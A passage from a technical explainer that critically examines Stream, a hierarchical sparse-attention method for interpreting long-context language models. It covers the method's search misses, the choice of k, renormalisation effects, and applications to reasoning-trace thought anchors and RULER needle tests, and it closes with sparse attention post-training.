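For 100,000 tokens, blocks of 32 and k = 10, the formula gives about 770 million dot products per head, about six and a half times fewer than the 5 billion for dense attention. At a million tokens, the reduction is about fiftyfold. Real programs have overheads that the formula leaves out. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (2026), which describes a later method that retrieves a fixed amount of text, found that full attention was still faster below about 16,000 tokens.

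The search outputs a list of k block numbers for each query block, or kT/b_q numbers per head. During the search the program needs to store only the current round's branches, so memory grows as O(T). Stream's pseudocode takes the causal mask as an input table with T² entries, which would make memory grow quadratically, but a program can instead compare block numbers to determine which block comes first. In the example each head needs 31,250 numbers. The lists for 31 of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B take 31 MB at four bytes per number. The dense patterns for the same layers would take about 5 TB if every head attended to the whole input, or 0.84 TB with the model's own local windows.

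Rosser and colleagues tested both predictions by measuring memory use and running time. A straight line fitted the memory measurements well, with an average R² of 0.93. The T log T curve fitted the running times less closely, with an R² of 0.73.

The subquadratic cost assumes that k stays fixed as the input length T grows. If longer inputs need proportionally more blocks, k grows with T and the cost is at least quadratic again.

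### How the search can miss the best block

Suppose the input has 16 key blocks, numbered 0 to 15, and k = 2. Block 6 contains the needle, the one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text. These are invented scores for the last query block:

| Block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **9** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

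The search starts with two branches, 0–7 and 8–15, and takes three rounds:

| Round | Branches, with the score of each one's first block | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3: 5, 4–7: 1, 8–11: 2, 12–15: 3 | 0–3 and 12–15 |
| 2 | 0–1: 5, 2–3: 2, 12–13: 3, 14–15: 1 | 0–1 and 12–13 |
| 3 | 0: 5, 1: 1, 12: 3, 13: 2 | 0 and 12 |

The right answer was blocks 6 and 0. Block 6 has by far the highest score, but the search never computes that score, because block 4 represents the whole branch 4–7 and scores only 1. The search keeps the needle only if block 4 scores in the top two. If the needle had been in block 8, the search would have scored it directly in the first round.

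In this example, the search scores only eight of the 16 blocks. With 3,125 blocks and k = 10, it scores about 100 and rejects some 97% of the text without examining it. Block 0 always gets a score, and it usually contains the attention sink, which in many heads will take up one of the k places. The query's own block can drop out, as block 15 does here. Stream's pseudocode has no rule against this, whereas Lee and colleagues guarded against it by always keeping a window of recent tokens and a few from the start of the input.

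The method assumes that neighbouring text gets similar attention scores, which Lee and colleagues call attention locality. They tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in a later version of their paper, *A Training-Free Sub-quadratic Cost Transformer Model Serving Framework with Hierarchically Pruned Attention* (2025). The difference between two keys' scores followed a bell curve centred near zero that widened as the keys moved apart. So locality holds on average, but it should be weakest in a needle test, which hides a sentence in unrelated text.

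The 2025 version also proves that the search beats random selection in a simple case. With two branches and k = 1, the branch whose centre token has the higher score is more likely to contain the best key. This guarantee doesn't apply to Stream, which reproduces the 2024 algorithm and so scores the first key instead of the centre one.

A needle near the end of one branch is closer to the first key of the next branch than to the first key of its own. With two branches, the centre of the correct branch is always at least as close to the needle as the centre of the other, but the same is true of first keys for only about three-quarters of positions. In the example, block 6 is two blocks from both block 4 and block 8, so locality doesn't help the search choose the branch that contains the needle. If the needle were in block 7, locality would favour the wrong branch.

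Using the first block has another disadvantage in a language model. Attention carries information only forwards, so the keys in block 4 contain no information from block 6. They can score well because the two passages share a subject or are close together, but the needle can't raise their score.

Lee and colleagues found that even the centre rule was hardly better than random in the final rounds, because the branches are then short and adjacent and their scores are very similar. Keeping all 32 tokens around each selected spot raised HiP's score on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, from 92% to 98% of full attention's. But it also more than doubled the time to process 128,000 tokens, so they left it out of the final method. Stream partly avoids the problem by stopping at blocks of 32 tokens and keeping everything inside them.

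These misses can reduce accuracy on long inputs. Lee and colleagues hid a five-digit passkey in repetitive text and asked Llama 3.1 8B for it. With full attention, the model found it every time. With HiP keeping 512 tokens per query, the model found it 96% of the time at 32,000 tokens, 50% at 64,000 and 19% at 128,000. Keeping 1,024 tokens per query raised accuracy at 128,000 tokens only to 33%.

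The experiment doesn't show whether the problem was a bad search or a small budget. Some evidence suggests it was the search. *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2026) cites work in which models using the exact top k keys while writing an answer matched or beat full attention on some long-input benchmarks. In *Long-Context Modeling with Dynamic Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Memory-Constrained LLM Inference*, Xiong, Zou and colleagues replace the fixed rule with a learned predictor of each stretch of text's importance and keep the language model frozen.

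### Choosing k

A smaller k makes the mask easier to read but makes the pruned model more likely to depart from the original output. Rosser and colleagues use binary search to find the smallest k at which the pruned model still produces two consecutive tokens of that output, lowering k when both tokens match and raising it when they don't.

The researchers considered using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity fell smoothly as k rose, so there was no obvious point at which to call the pruned model good enough, whereas the two-token test gives a yes or no. To support this test, they varied k and counted how many consecutive tokens matched. Once k was large enough for two tokens to match, the model typically reproduced the entire output at any higher value.

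This is reasonable evidence that the output is stable above the threshold, but weaker evidence that the mask contains the relevant text, because some pairs of tokens are much easier to reproduce than others. Two tokens from a hidden number are hard to guess without the needle, but a mask could drop every important passage and still reproduce "so the" as the next two tokens of a model's reasoning.

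Binary search also assumes that a larger k never gives a worse result. Stream doesn't guarantee this, because k determines where the branches begin. With k = 2 in the 16-block example, Stream scores block 4 directly in the first round. With k = 3, block 4 falls in the branch 2–4, and whether Stream keeps it depends on block 2. A larger k can therefore drop a block that a smaller k kept. The ablation suggests that this rarely changes the output, but binary search may not find the smallest k that works.

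Rosser and colleagues describe Stream as interpretability in one pass, but this is true only if the analyst already knows k. Otherwise, each value tried needs another run, and they estimate that the search takes log₂ k runs. For 3,125 blocks, a search over the full range takes about 12. They report that a run with Stream takes less time than two ordinary runs, so the full search could take nearly as long as 24 ordinary runs. This is still far less compute than patching edges one at a time.

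The first trials also use the most compute. A standard binary search over 3,125 blocks starts near k = 1,563, and when k is half of all blocks, compute grows at least with T². An analyst could avoid this by starting at k = 1, doubling k until the two tokens match, and then searching between the last two values.

### The first three layers

Stream leaves the first three layers dense, as Lee and colleagues advised. They found that early layers spread attention broadly over the text, so keeping only the top scores there does a lot of damage. Perplexity improved with each early layer they left dense, and improved most when they went from two to three. Rosser and colleagues repeated the experiment for Stream and also chose three.

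Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in a model where every head attends to the whole input, three dense layers make the total computation quadratic again. Gemma 3 avoids this because its first five layers are local, so their computation grows only linearly with input length.

The dense layers cause a different problem for interpretation, because information can travel a long way in three layers without appearing in any mask. Suppose a head in layer 2 copies part of the needle from block 6 to block 9, and a later head copies it from there to the answer. Stream would show an edge from block 9 to the answer, but an analyst reading block 9 would find nothing relevant.

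A possible remedy is to run the search several times with randomly shifted split points and keep every block that any run selects. When HiP's inventors tried this, it recovered edges that a single search had missed. In Llama 2 7B, the method with no dense layers did about as well on Wikipedia text as ordinary HiP with three dense layers. It takes a few times more computation than one search and produces a larger mask.

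### What renormalising does to the weights

Even if the search keeps the right blocks, the pruned model can behave differently from the original because the softmax divides by a smaller sum.

In the earlier example, a key that scores 5 above 9,999 others gets a weight of 0.015 in full attention. If Stream keeps ten blocks of 32 tokens, including this key, 319 other keys remain and the weight rises to e⁵ / (e⁵ + 319), or 0.32. The head now copies about 22 times as much from that token, even though the score has not changed.

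The size of the effect depends on how much of the original attention the mask keeps. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), which describes a model built for sparse attention, calls this share coverage. If coverage is c, every surviving weight grows by a factor of 1/c, and for a given set of scores and values the head's outputs are related by

full output = c × pruned output + (1 − c) × output from the discarded keys alone

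In the example c is 0.046, so more than 95% of what the head originally wrote came from keys that the mask removes.

A pruned run can therefore succeed for different reasons than the full run. In the full run, this head may contribute almost nothing, while the model finds the needle through another head or many weak paths. In the pruned run, the same head delivers the needle at 22 times the strength, and both runs produce the same token. The analyst would then credit the answer to a route that the original model hardly used. Pruning might even produce a correct answer where the full model fails, since it helped restore some accuracy to Gollapudi and colleagues' retrieval model.

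*Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity* points out that discarding blocks shifts the attention weights, so judging the pruning by those weights means using a measure that the pruning has already changed. Stream may have a similar problem across layers. If it applies each mask in the same pass that finds it, later layers compute their queries and keys from a residual stream that earlier pruning has changed, so their masks identify the strongest blocks in the pruned model, not the original.

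This matters little for some heads. A head that puts 80% of its attention on the first token has coverage of at least 0.8 as long as the mask keeps block 0, so its other remaining weights grow by at most a quarter. The risk is in heads with diffuse attention, which long inputs also affect most.

An analyst can find out which kind a head is by measuring its coverage, which means comparing the sum of exponentials over the kept keys with the full sum that FlashAttention already computes for every row. This takes quadratic computation but little memory, and the model has to process these inputs anyway. A stricter test would keep the surviving edges at their original weights and replace the discarded part with an average. If the model still gave the same answer, the inflated weights could not be the reason.

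### What Stream leaves out

Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for Stream, and they note that it covers only attention, not the MLPs or the residual stream. They describe the two-token criterion as a practical heuristic that may not capture the complete causal path.

The first limit is that Stream ranks edges by attention score, so it uses only the QK circuit. A head may attend strongly to a block and copy almost nothing from it, as heads do with attention sinks. The two-token test intervenes on all the discarded edges at once. If it succeeds, the remaining edges are enough for the pruned model to produce two tokens, but any one of them might be irrelevant. Stream also keeps k blocks for every query block in every head, even when fewer would be enough. For 100,000 tokens and k = 10, it would keep about 7.75 million pairs of blocks across the 31 pruned layers of Gemma 3 4B, each standing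 for 1,024 pairs of tokens, which is too many for anyone to read.

Stream leaves out the MLPs, so even on the five-word prompt "The keys to the cabinet" it would miss the MLP that marks "keys" as plural. Rosser and colleagues propose adding MLPs and the residual stream in future work. They also want theoretical guarantees about which kinds of circuit survive a given level of pruning, and blocks whose boundaries follow those of sentences and paragraphs.

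Another limit is that a fixed k prunes late positions more severely than early ones. With k = 10, the tenth query block can keep everything before it, while the last of 3,125 blocks keeps 0.3% of what precedes it. The last block usually produces the answer. Rosser and colleagues suggest letting k vary.

Some methods designed for speed already use a rule of this kind. *Twilight* borrows the idea of top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to a chosen share p. For an analyst, this would set a minimum for coverage, so no weight could grow by more than a factor of 1/p. But some heads could be pruned only slightly. With p = 0.9, the head in the earlier example would have to keep nearly 9,000 of its 10,000 keys.

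Rosser and colleagues add that a new discovery made with Stream would truly validate it. So far they have applied it to reasoning traces and hidden sentences, where earlier research gave them a good idea of what to look for.

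## Stream applied to reasoning traces and hidden sentences

Rosser and colleagues tried Stream on needle-in-a-haystack tests and on the traces, sometimes thousands of tokens long, that a reasoning model writes before answering a mathematics problem.

### Thought anchors

The work on reasoning traces builds on *Thought Anchors* (2025), in which Bogdan, Macar and colleagues looked for sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning, which they called thought anchors. Their main model was DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and picked ten hard ones that it solved 25 to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each, for a total of 20 traces averaging 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

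A simple way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model just before and just after it, ask for an answer each time, and see how much the answers change. By this measure, calculations matter most. But a calculation may be the inevitable result of a plan the model made 20 sentences earlier, and this method underrates the plan because the model still can't give the right answer when interrupted just after it.

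Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. For each sentence S, they generated 100 continuations that start after S and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes some other sentence in its place. They then compared the final answers:

importance(S) = D_KL[ answers when another sentence replaces S ‖ answers when S stays ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions diverge. Suppose 90% of continuations reach the right answer with S and 40% without it, and the rest all give the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

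The comparison counts only replacements that differ in meaning from S, according to a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. For example, in one trace the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. At sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal instead, which leads to the correct answer, 19. When the researchers resampled that sentence, one replacement proposed the same conversion in other words and also led to 19. Counting that replacement would have made sentence 13 look less important than it was.

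By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, is that always the case?", mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. A smaller Llama-based model gave a similar result.

Resampling provides good evidence because it tests what the model does, but it takes a lot of compute. Sampling a hundred continuations at each of 144 sentences produces 14,400 per trace. If each is about half the trace's length, the model must generate some 30 million tokens to analyse a trace of 4,208. The amount of generated text grows with the square of the trace's length, since a longer trace has more sentences to test and more text to regenerate after each one.

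### Receiver heads

Inspecting attention takes much less computation, so Bogdan and colleagues checked whether it points to the same sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences. They then averaged each column of the resulting table to measure how much attention each sentence gets from later ones. They left out pairs fewer than four sentences apart, because neighbouring sentences attend to each other anyway.

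Most heads spread their attention fairly evenly, but some, which the researchers call receiver heads, repeatedly attend to the same few sentences. The researchers found these heads using kurtosis, which is high when a few of a head's column scores are much larger than the rest. It is the average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ over those scores, minus 3. If one sentence out of 144 received all the attention, the kurtosis would be 142. If two shared it equally, it would be about 70.

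Heads' kurtosis scores on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half, so whether a head is a receiver head is fairly stable across problems. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences. The average correlation between pairs of them was 0.60, only modestly higher than the 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

The link to importance is weaker still. Across the 20 traces, the rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head attention and its effect on later sentences under resampling averaged 0.22. It was positive in 18 of them, so the link is probably real, but the correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. The two measures also differ for sentences in which the model checks its own work. Receiver heads attend strongly to these sentences, but resampling shows that they have little effect on the final answer.

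Bogdan and colleagues also ablated the receiver heads. Their model has 1,920 heads in total, and with all of them intact it solved 64% of a new set of problems. Removing the 128 strongest receiver heads made no significant difference. Removing 512 lowered accuracy to 28%, compared with 37% when they removed other heads from the same layers. Receiver heads seem to matter more than average for reasoning, but the effect appeared only when they removed over a quarter of the model's heads.

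A third method cuts all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measures how the model's predictions change in each later sentence. Its results correlated with those from resampling at 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The test is causal and takes far less compute than resampling, but it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training.

### Stream on a smaller model

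Rosser and colleagues followed this design with a smaller model from the same family, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-1.5B. They ran it ten times on each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and again kept ten problems that it solved 25 to 75% of the time. They used blocks of 32 tokens instead of sentences, to match Stream's query blocks, and had GPT-4o label each block with its role in the reasoning, such as planning or calculation.

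They first looked for receiver heads by averaging attention over the blocks and measuring kurtosis. For each candidate, they ran Stream and compared its mask with the full attention pattern at 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens. Stream pruned 97 to 99% of the links while the model still produced the same next two tokens. The blocks that received the most attention in the full pattern still stood out in the mask.

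The pruned share would rise with trace length even if attention became no sparser. A 3,000-token trace has 94 blocks and a 10,000-token trace has 313, so keeping three blocks per row prunes 97% of the first and 99% of the second, which means the same k fits both ends of the reported range.

The survival of the peaks is also less surprising than it seems. With k = 3 and 313 query blocks, a mask keeps about 930 pairs of query and key blocks, an average of three per key block. If half of the later blocks attend strongly to a single early block, that block appears in over a hundred pairs. Stream selects blocks for their high attention scores, so heavily attended blocks should dominate the mask unless the search misses them. The comparison shows that the search mostly found them in these heads, which is useful to know given how much text it skips. It can't show that the blocks were important to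 the reasoning, because that inference depends on the link between attention and importance, which was weak in the original study and which Rosser and colleagues didn't retest by resampling.

A natural next step would be to block attention to individual sentences. An analyst could mask only the blocks that Stream identifies as anchors, then mask an equal number of other blocks at similar positions, and compare how much each degrades the model's output.

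### What makes up the memory saving

Rosser and colleagues report that the masks take 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the dense patterns. Most of this reduction comes from storing the masks in blocks, not from finding the right links. Each block of 32 by 32 tokens replaces 1,024 separate weights with one entry, which alone reduces memory by a factor of about 1,000. Pruning accounts for the remaining factor of 27 to 66.

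For one head, with two bytes per weight and four bytes per block number, the amounts are:

| What the analyst stores | 10,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every attention weight | 200 MB | 2 TB |
| An average for each 32 × 32 block | 0.2 MB | 2 GB |
| Stream's list of blocks, with k = 3 | 0.004 MB | 0.4 MB |

At 10,000 tokens, the list is about 53,000 times smaller than the full pattern, close to the 60,000 that Rosser and colleagues give for that length. But block averages fit easily on a laptop at that length, and they keep information that the list of block numbers omits, such as how much weaker the fourth-strongest block was than the third. A program can compute them by processing a few rows at a time, much as FlashAttention does. The case for pruning is much stronger at a million tokens, where the averages take up 2 GB for each of several hundred heads, more than most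 machines can hold.

The saving also excludes the computation used to choose a head. In the reasoning study, the researchers picked candidate heads by the kurtosis of block averages, and in the needle study, they extracted full patterns from the head with the highest kurtosis. Calculating block averages requires every attention score, so this step takes quadratic computation even if Stream itself then takes less.

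### Peaks at the start and the end

Rosser and colleagues also compared the roles of the most attended blocks at 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. The strongest peaks were consistently at the start of the trace, where the model restates the problem, and at the end, where it gives its final answer. They suspect that neither peak is very informative about reasoning.

The peak at the start probably reflects the attention sink. A head that sends nearly all its attention to the first block, whatever the text, has close to the highest possible kurtosis, so a search for receiver heads may well find idle ones.

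The peak at the end probably reflects how close the last blocks are to the blocks that attend to them. A block's score is the average attention it receives from later blocks. The fifth block from the end has only four later blocks, all nearby, while the fifth from the start of a 10,000-token trace has 308, most of them far away. Bogdan and colleagues also describe an opposing effect, in which attention from later sentences is spread over more earlier text, lowering the scores of anything that appears late. They see no reason why the two effects should cancel, though their exploratory checks gave no sign that either had invalidated their findings.

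Between the two ends, the longer traces matched the original study fairly well, with peaks at plans, doubts and self-checks. At 1,000 tokens, however, calculations dominated, whereas Bogdan and colleagues' receiver heads paid the least attention to calculations. The researchers changed both the model and the unit of text, so it is hard to say which caused the difference.

A more serious problem is that the receiver heads changed. Rosser and colleagues found them harder to identify in longer contexts, where different heads scored highest at different lengths, and they call for more research before anyone relies on the result. Different heads may take over the role as a trace grows, but the measure could also produce this change. The highest possible kurtosis rises with the number of blocks, from about 92 at 3,000 tokens to 311 at 10,000, so the score of a head with one sharp peak rises relative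 to that of a head with several broad ones. And when a few heads have similar scores, small changes in the text can reorder them. Ranking all the heads at several lengths of the same trace, and correlating the ranks, would show whether a stable group exists. Until then, an analyst can't assume that a receiver head found on a short trace will play the same role on a long one.

### Hidden sentences in Gemma 3 1B

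For the needle study, Rosser and colleagues switched to Gemma 3 1B and generated prompts with RULER, a benchmark from Nvidia. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes 13 tasks with adjustable length and difficulty. The simplest hides a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" among essays or repeated filler, then asks for the number.

On prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, Stream discarded 90 to 96% of the links, and the model still reproduced two consecutive tokens of the needle. The plotted masks show the link to the needle. This test provides better evidence than the reasoning study because a hidden number is hard to guess. If the model produces the number after pruning, some route from the needle must have remained, either through the mask or through the three layers that Stream leaves dense. Two tokens are still a weak test, because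 Gemma 3 reads numbers one digit at a time, and a model with no route from the needle would guess two digits correctly about once in a hundred tries.

Rosser and colleagues then varied the needle's position and the amount of pruning. Language models often retrieve needles best near the start or end of a text and worst in the middle. With Stream, retrieval held up best for needles near the start as the text grew, while retrieval near the end weakened and began to fail above 8,000 tokens.

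How much pruning caused the failures is unclear, because the formula and the text contradict each other. The researchers set k through a quantity s between 0 and 1, which they call effective sparsity:

k = ⌊1 + (T/b_q − 1) · s⌋

The Stream paper states that a larger s means more pruning, but in the formula as printed, a larger s gives a larger k, which keeps more blocks. For example, with 8,000 tokens and 250 blocks, s = 0.1 gives k = 25 and s = 0.9 gives k = 225.

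The paper reports the failures at s of 0.1 or more. If the text is right and the formula should have 1 − s in place of s, Stream lost late needles even while keeping 225 of 250 blocks, which would be a very poor result. If the formula is right, the failures begin at k = 25 and continue as Stream keeps more blocks, which makes little sense. A more plausible explanation is that the formula is right but the inequality should be reversed, so that failures occurred when Stream kept a tenth of the blocks or fewer. The failures would then be close to the 90 to 96% pruning of the main result. The published code might show which reading is correct.

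The researchers attribute the pattern to the constant k, which does prune late rows hardest, but this doesn't fully explain it. The answer comes from the last block wherever the needle is, so pruning that block's row too hard should hurt retrieval of early and late needles alike.

Early needles have more indirect routes than late ones. With 313 blocks and k = 25, a needle in block 10 is followed by 15 blocks that can keep everything before them, so they can all pick up its content and pass it on. A needle in block 290 is followed by only 23 blocks, each of which keeps less than 9% of the text before it. Letting k vary with position would help under either explanation. An analyst could separate the two by raising k only for the last block. If the model then retrieved late needles, the shortage of indirect routes would not have been the problem.

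### Subtracting one mask from another

Rosser and colleagues also tried to find the route by which the needle reaches the answer. They used a 1,000-token prompt with the needle near the middle. The model retrieved the needle with k = 6 but failed with k = 3. They subtracted the k = 3 masks from the k = 6 masks in every layer and head and weighted the remaining links by their scores. They then drew the links on a path from needle to output in red and the others in blue.

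Subtraction is a sensible way to narrow the search for the retrieval route. Something the model gained between k = 3 and k = 6 made retrieval possible, and the subtraction removes much of the routine attention present in both runs. However, the red paths may leave out parts of the route and include links that played no role.

The most obvious gap in the plot is any link that both masks contain. Suppose the needle's content moves from block 16 to block 20 in one layer and from block 20 to the last block in another. If the k = 3 mask contained the first link but not the second, subtraction would erase the first, and the plot would no longer show a path from the needle.

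Other links may result from the successful retrieval. Once a middle layer in the k = 6 run has retrieved the number, the vectors at the end of the prompt change, so later heads compute different queries from them and may attend to different blocks. The two runs also rescale the surviving weights by different amounts, so a link that appears in both masks may carry the needle's content strongly enough for retrieval in only one of them.

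Subtraction also leaves many links. A 1,000-token prompt has 32 blocks, and a full mask keeps 177 pairs of blocks per head with k = 6 and 93 with k = 3, so at least 84 pairs per head remain after subtraction. If k = 5 also fails, subtracting its mask instead could leave as few as 27. Even at k = 6, Stream prunes only 83% of the table, less than in the headline results.

Two more runs would test the red paths directly. The analyst could add only the red links to the k = 3 mask and check whether the model finds the needle, then remove only the red links from the k = 6 mask and check whether it fails to. If both happened, the red paths would causally explain the pruned model's answer on that prompt. Removing the same links from the unpruned model would show whether it relies on them too.

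Harder RULER tasks would also help. Hsieh and colleagues built the benchmark because they regard finding a single needle as a superficial test. Almost all of the 17 models they tried were close to perfect at it, but only half did acceptably on the full set of tasks at 32,000 tokens. In one task, the model has to retrieve one of several hidden needles, so an analyst could see whether the red paths lead to the right needle or to anything that looks like one. Another scatters a chain of assignments through the text, such as X2 = X1 and X3 = X2. The analyst knows in advance which statements the model has to connect, and could check whether Stream's paths include them all.

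### Twenty thousand tokens and a million

Rosser and colleagues present their approach as a framework for million-token contexts and speak of analysing 100,000 tokens on consumer hardware, but the longest input in either case study was 20,000 tokens. A million-token input would be 50 times as long and have 2,500 times as many attention edges. Gemma 3 1B could not have processed one, since the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives its limit as 32,000 tokens.

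Stream's computation is near-linear only if k stays fixed as the text grows, and the needle results also raise doubt about that. Pruning 90% of a 1,000-token table leaves about three blocks per row, while pruning 96% at 20,000 tokens leaves about 25, so k seems to have grown roughly eightfold while the text grew twentyfold. With k = 25 at 20,000 tokens, the search needs about 160 million dot products per head, even if it stops as soon as every branch is a single block, compared with 200 million for dense attention. If k kept growing at the same rate, it would be near 390 at a million tokens, and the search would take about a third of the computation of dense attention, rather than the fiftieth it takes with k = 10. But this trend rests on only two points, and k hardly seemed to grow in the reasoning traces, so its growth probably depends on the task, which would be easy to measure.

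Models with sparse attention can now run on long inputs, but their behavior at that length is harder to explain. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* reports RULER scores at up to a million tokens for a model trained on 8,000-token texts. Two months after Stream appeared, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* still described interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

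Stream's code is public, but nobody outside the original team seems to have published a replication or a new use of it by December 2026. Researchers have used thought anchors more widely. *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples a sentence repeatedly to measure its resilience, roughly whether the model produces the same idea again after it is removed. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) is about making it harder to train other models on a reasoning model's output. It finds anchors in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model using the kurtosis of its attention heads, as Bogdan and colleagues did.

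## Retraining a model to attend to fewer tokens

Stream doesn't change a model's weights, so it can remove only the attention that the model can already do without. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead continue training a finished model with a penalty on attention edges, so that it learns to do the same work with far fewer of them. (A December 2025 version was titled *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*.) Their models, which had up to 7 billion parameters, predicted text almost as well as before while using less than half a percent of their attention edges. The aim is only to leave less attention to explain. The models don't run any faster, because the method still computes every attention score.

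### A gate on every edge

The method comes from *SPARTAN*, in which Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) trained a transformer to predict the next state of a scene of moving objects from the current one, with one token per object. They wanted the attention pattern to show which objects were affecting which at each moment. For example, two billiard balls affect each other if they are about to collide, but not if they are on opposite sides of the table. Ordinary attention doesn't show this reliably. A model can predict a ball's path correctly while also giving some weight to irrelevant objects, and training doesn't ensure that the relevant object gets the most weight. Keeping only the strongest edges, as Stream does for text, may therefore retain useless ones and lose a necessary one.

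Lei and colleagues gave every edge a gate that is either open or closed, and Draye and colleagues use the same gate for language. If q(t) is the query at position t and k(s) the key at position s, then

A(t, s) = 1 with probability σ(q(t)ᵀ k(s)), and 0 otherwise

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This function turns any number into a probability: 0.5 when x is 0, 0.98 when x is 4 and 0.02 when x is −4. The head then adds up the value vectors v(s) as usual, but only those with open gates:

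sum over s of A(t, s) · weight(t, s) · v(s)

The head in the example "The keys to the cabinet" produced the scores 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1 at "cabinet". Those scores are dot products divided by √d, but the gate uses the undivided dot products. With d = 64, these are 0, 24, 0, 0 and 8, so three gates open half the time and two open almost always, for an expected total of 3.5 edges. If retraining lowers all five dot products by 12, the attention weights stay the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But the dot products become −12, 12, −12, −12 and −4, so the expected number of edges falls to 1.02, and nearly always only the gate for "keys" opens.

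An edge that passes the gate keeps its original weight, in this case 0.78, because the gate acts after the softmax and doesn't renormalise the remaining weights. In Stream, the remaining weights increase to make up for those removed. Pruning with this gate therefore can't turn a weak edge into a strong one, although retraining can still change the scores themselves.

A head can also close all its gates and write nothing, which removes the need for an attention sink. In the original GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, attention to the start marker is high in almost every layer. After retraining, it is concentrated in the first three layers and is close to zero in most later ones. An analyst ranking the retrained model's edges by strength would therefore find fewer at the top that carry no information.

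Long inputs can still reduce the attention weights on open edges, because a token with a closed gate sends no information but still counts in the softmax's sum. The gate and the softmax use the same dot product, so a token with a closed gate usually has a negative score and adds less than 1 to the sum, but a long input has many thousands of these tokens.

Draye and colleagues argue against the simpler rule of keeping the k highest-scoring keys for each query. A good k is hard to choose, and too small a k damages the model. A fixed k also makes every head attend to the same number of tokens in every context, even though one head may need a dozen and another none.

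### Fewer edges at the same loss

During training, Draye and colleagues minimise the expected number of open gates, which for one head is

sum over t and s of σ(q(t)ᵀ k(s))

A penalty on the attention weights themselves would shrink some of them but never make them zero. Gates can be exactly zero, but they are difficult to train because training needs a gradient, and a switch between 0 and 1 has none. The method gets around this with the standard Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the switch with a smooth curve when computing gradients. The forward pass still uses gates that are fully open or fully closed.

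With nothing to oppose the penalty, the model would close every gate. So the training also sets a limit τ on the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next). The researchers set τ slightly above the original model's loss and solve

max over λ > 0, min over θ of [ expected edges in all layers + λ · (loss − τ) ]

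where θ stands for the model's weights and λ is a multiplier that the training adjusts as it goes. When the loss is above τ, λ rises and the model concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below τ, λ falls and the pressure to close gates grows. About 100,000 steps into one run the loss suddenly jumped, and the pressure eased until the model had recovered. Lei and colleagues had adopted this scheme because a fixed penalty was difficult to set: if it was too strong, their model lost all its connections. For language, Draye and colleagues add a second safeguard, distillation, which penalises the new model when its next-token probabilities depart from the original's.

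They also dropped something from SPARTAN that could matter on long inputs. Lei and colleagues penalised the number of paths through all the layers, including those that pass through other tokens, using the matrix

(A_L + I) … (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I)

where A_ℓ holds the gates of layer ℓ, and I, the identity matrix, stands for information that stays in place. Draye and colleagues penalise only the edges in each layer. Suppose that ten late words in a text each need something from ten early words. Direct links take 100 edges and make 100 paths. A relay, in which the early words write to one word in the middle and the late words read from it, takes 20 edges but makes 120 paths. The original penalty slightly favours the direct links, while the one for language makes the relay five times cheaper. If the retrained models do use relays, an analyst tracing an answer backwards will often arrive at an unremarkable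 word in the middle of the text and have to work out what it was holding.

### What the retrained models look like

Retraining raised GPT-2's loss from 3.48 to 3.50 and left the model using 0.22% of its attention edges. For OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29 and 0.44% of the edges remain. Perplexity rose slightly, by 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. The sparse OLMo stays close to the original on standard benchmarks. Retraining took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo, on a single H100 chip.

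The researchers tested whether this makes circuits smaller by patching each head or edge separately, ranking them by effect, and counting how many it took to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. In one test, GPT-2 reads a string of letters, then most of the same string again, and has to supply the next letter. Reaching 90% took 61 of the 144 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse version. In those nine, each token attends to a single earlier position at a fixed distance, which is the pattern of an induction head, a head that finds where the current text occurred before and copies what came next.

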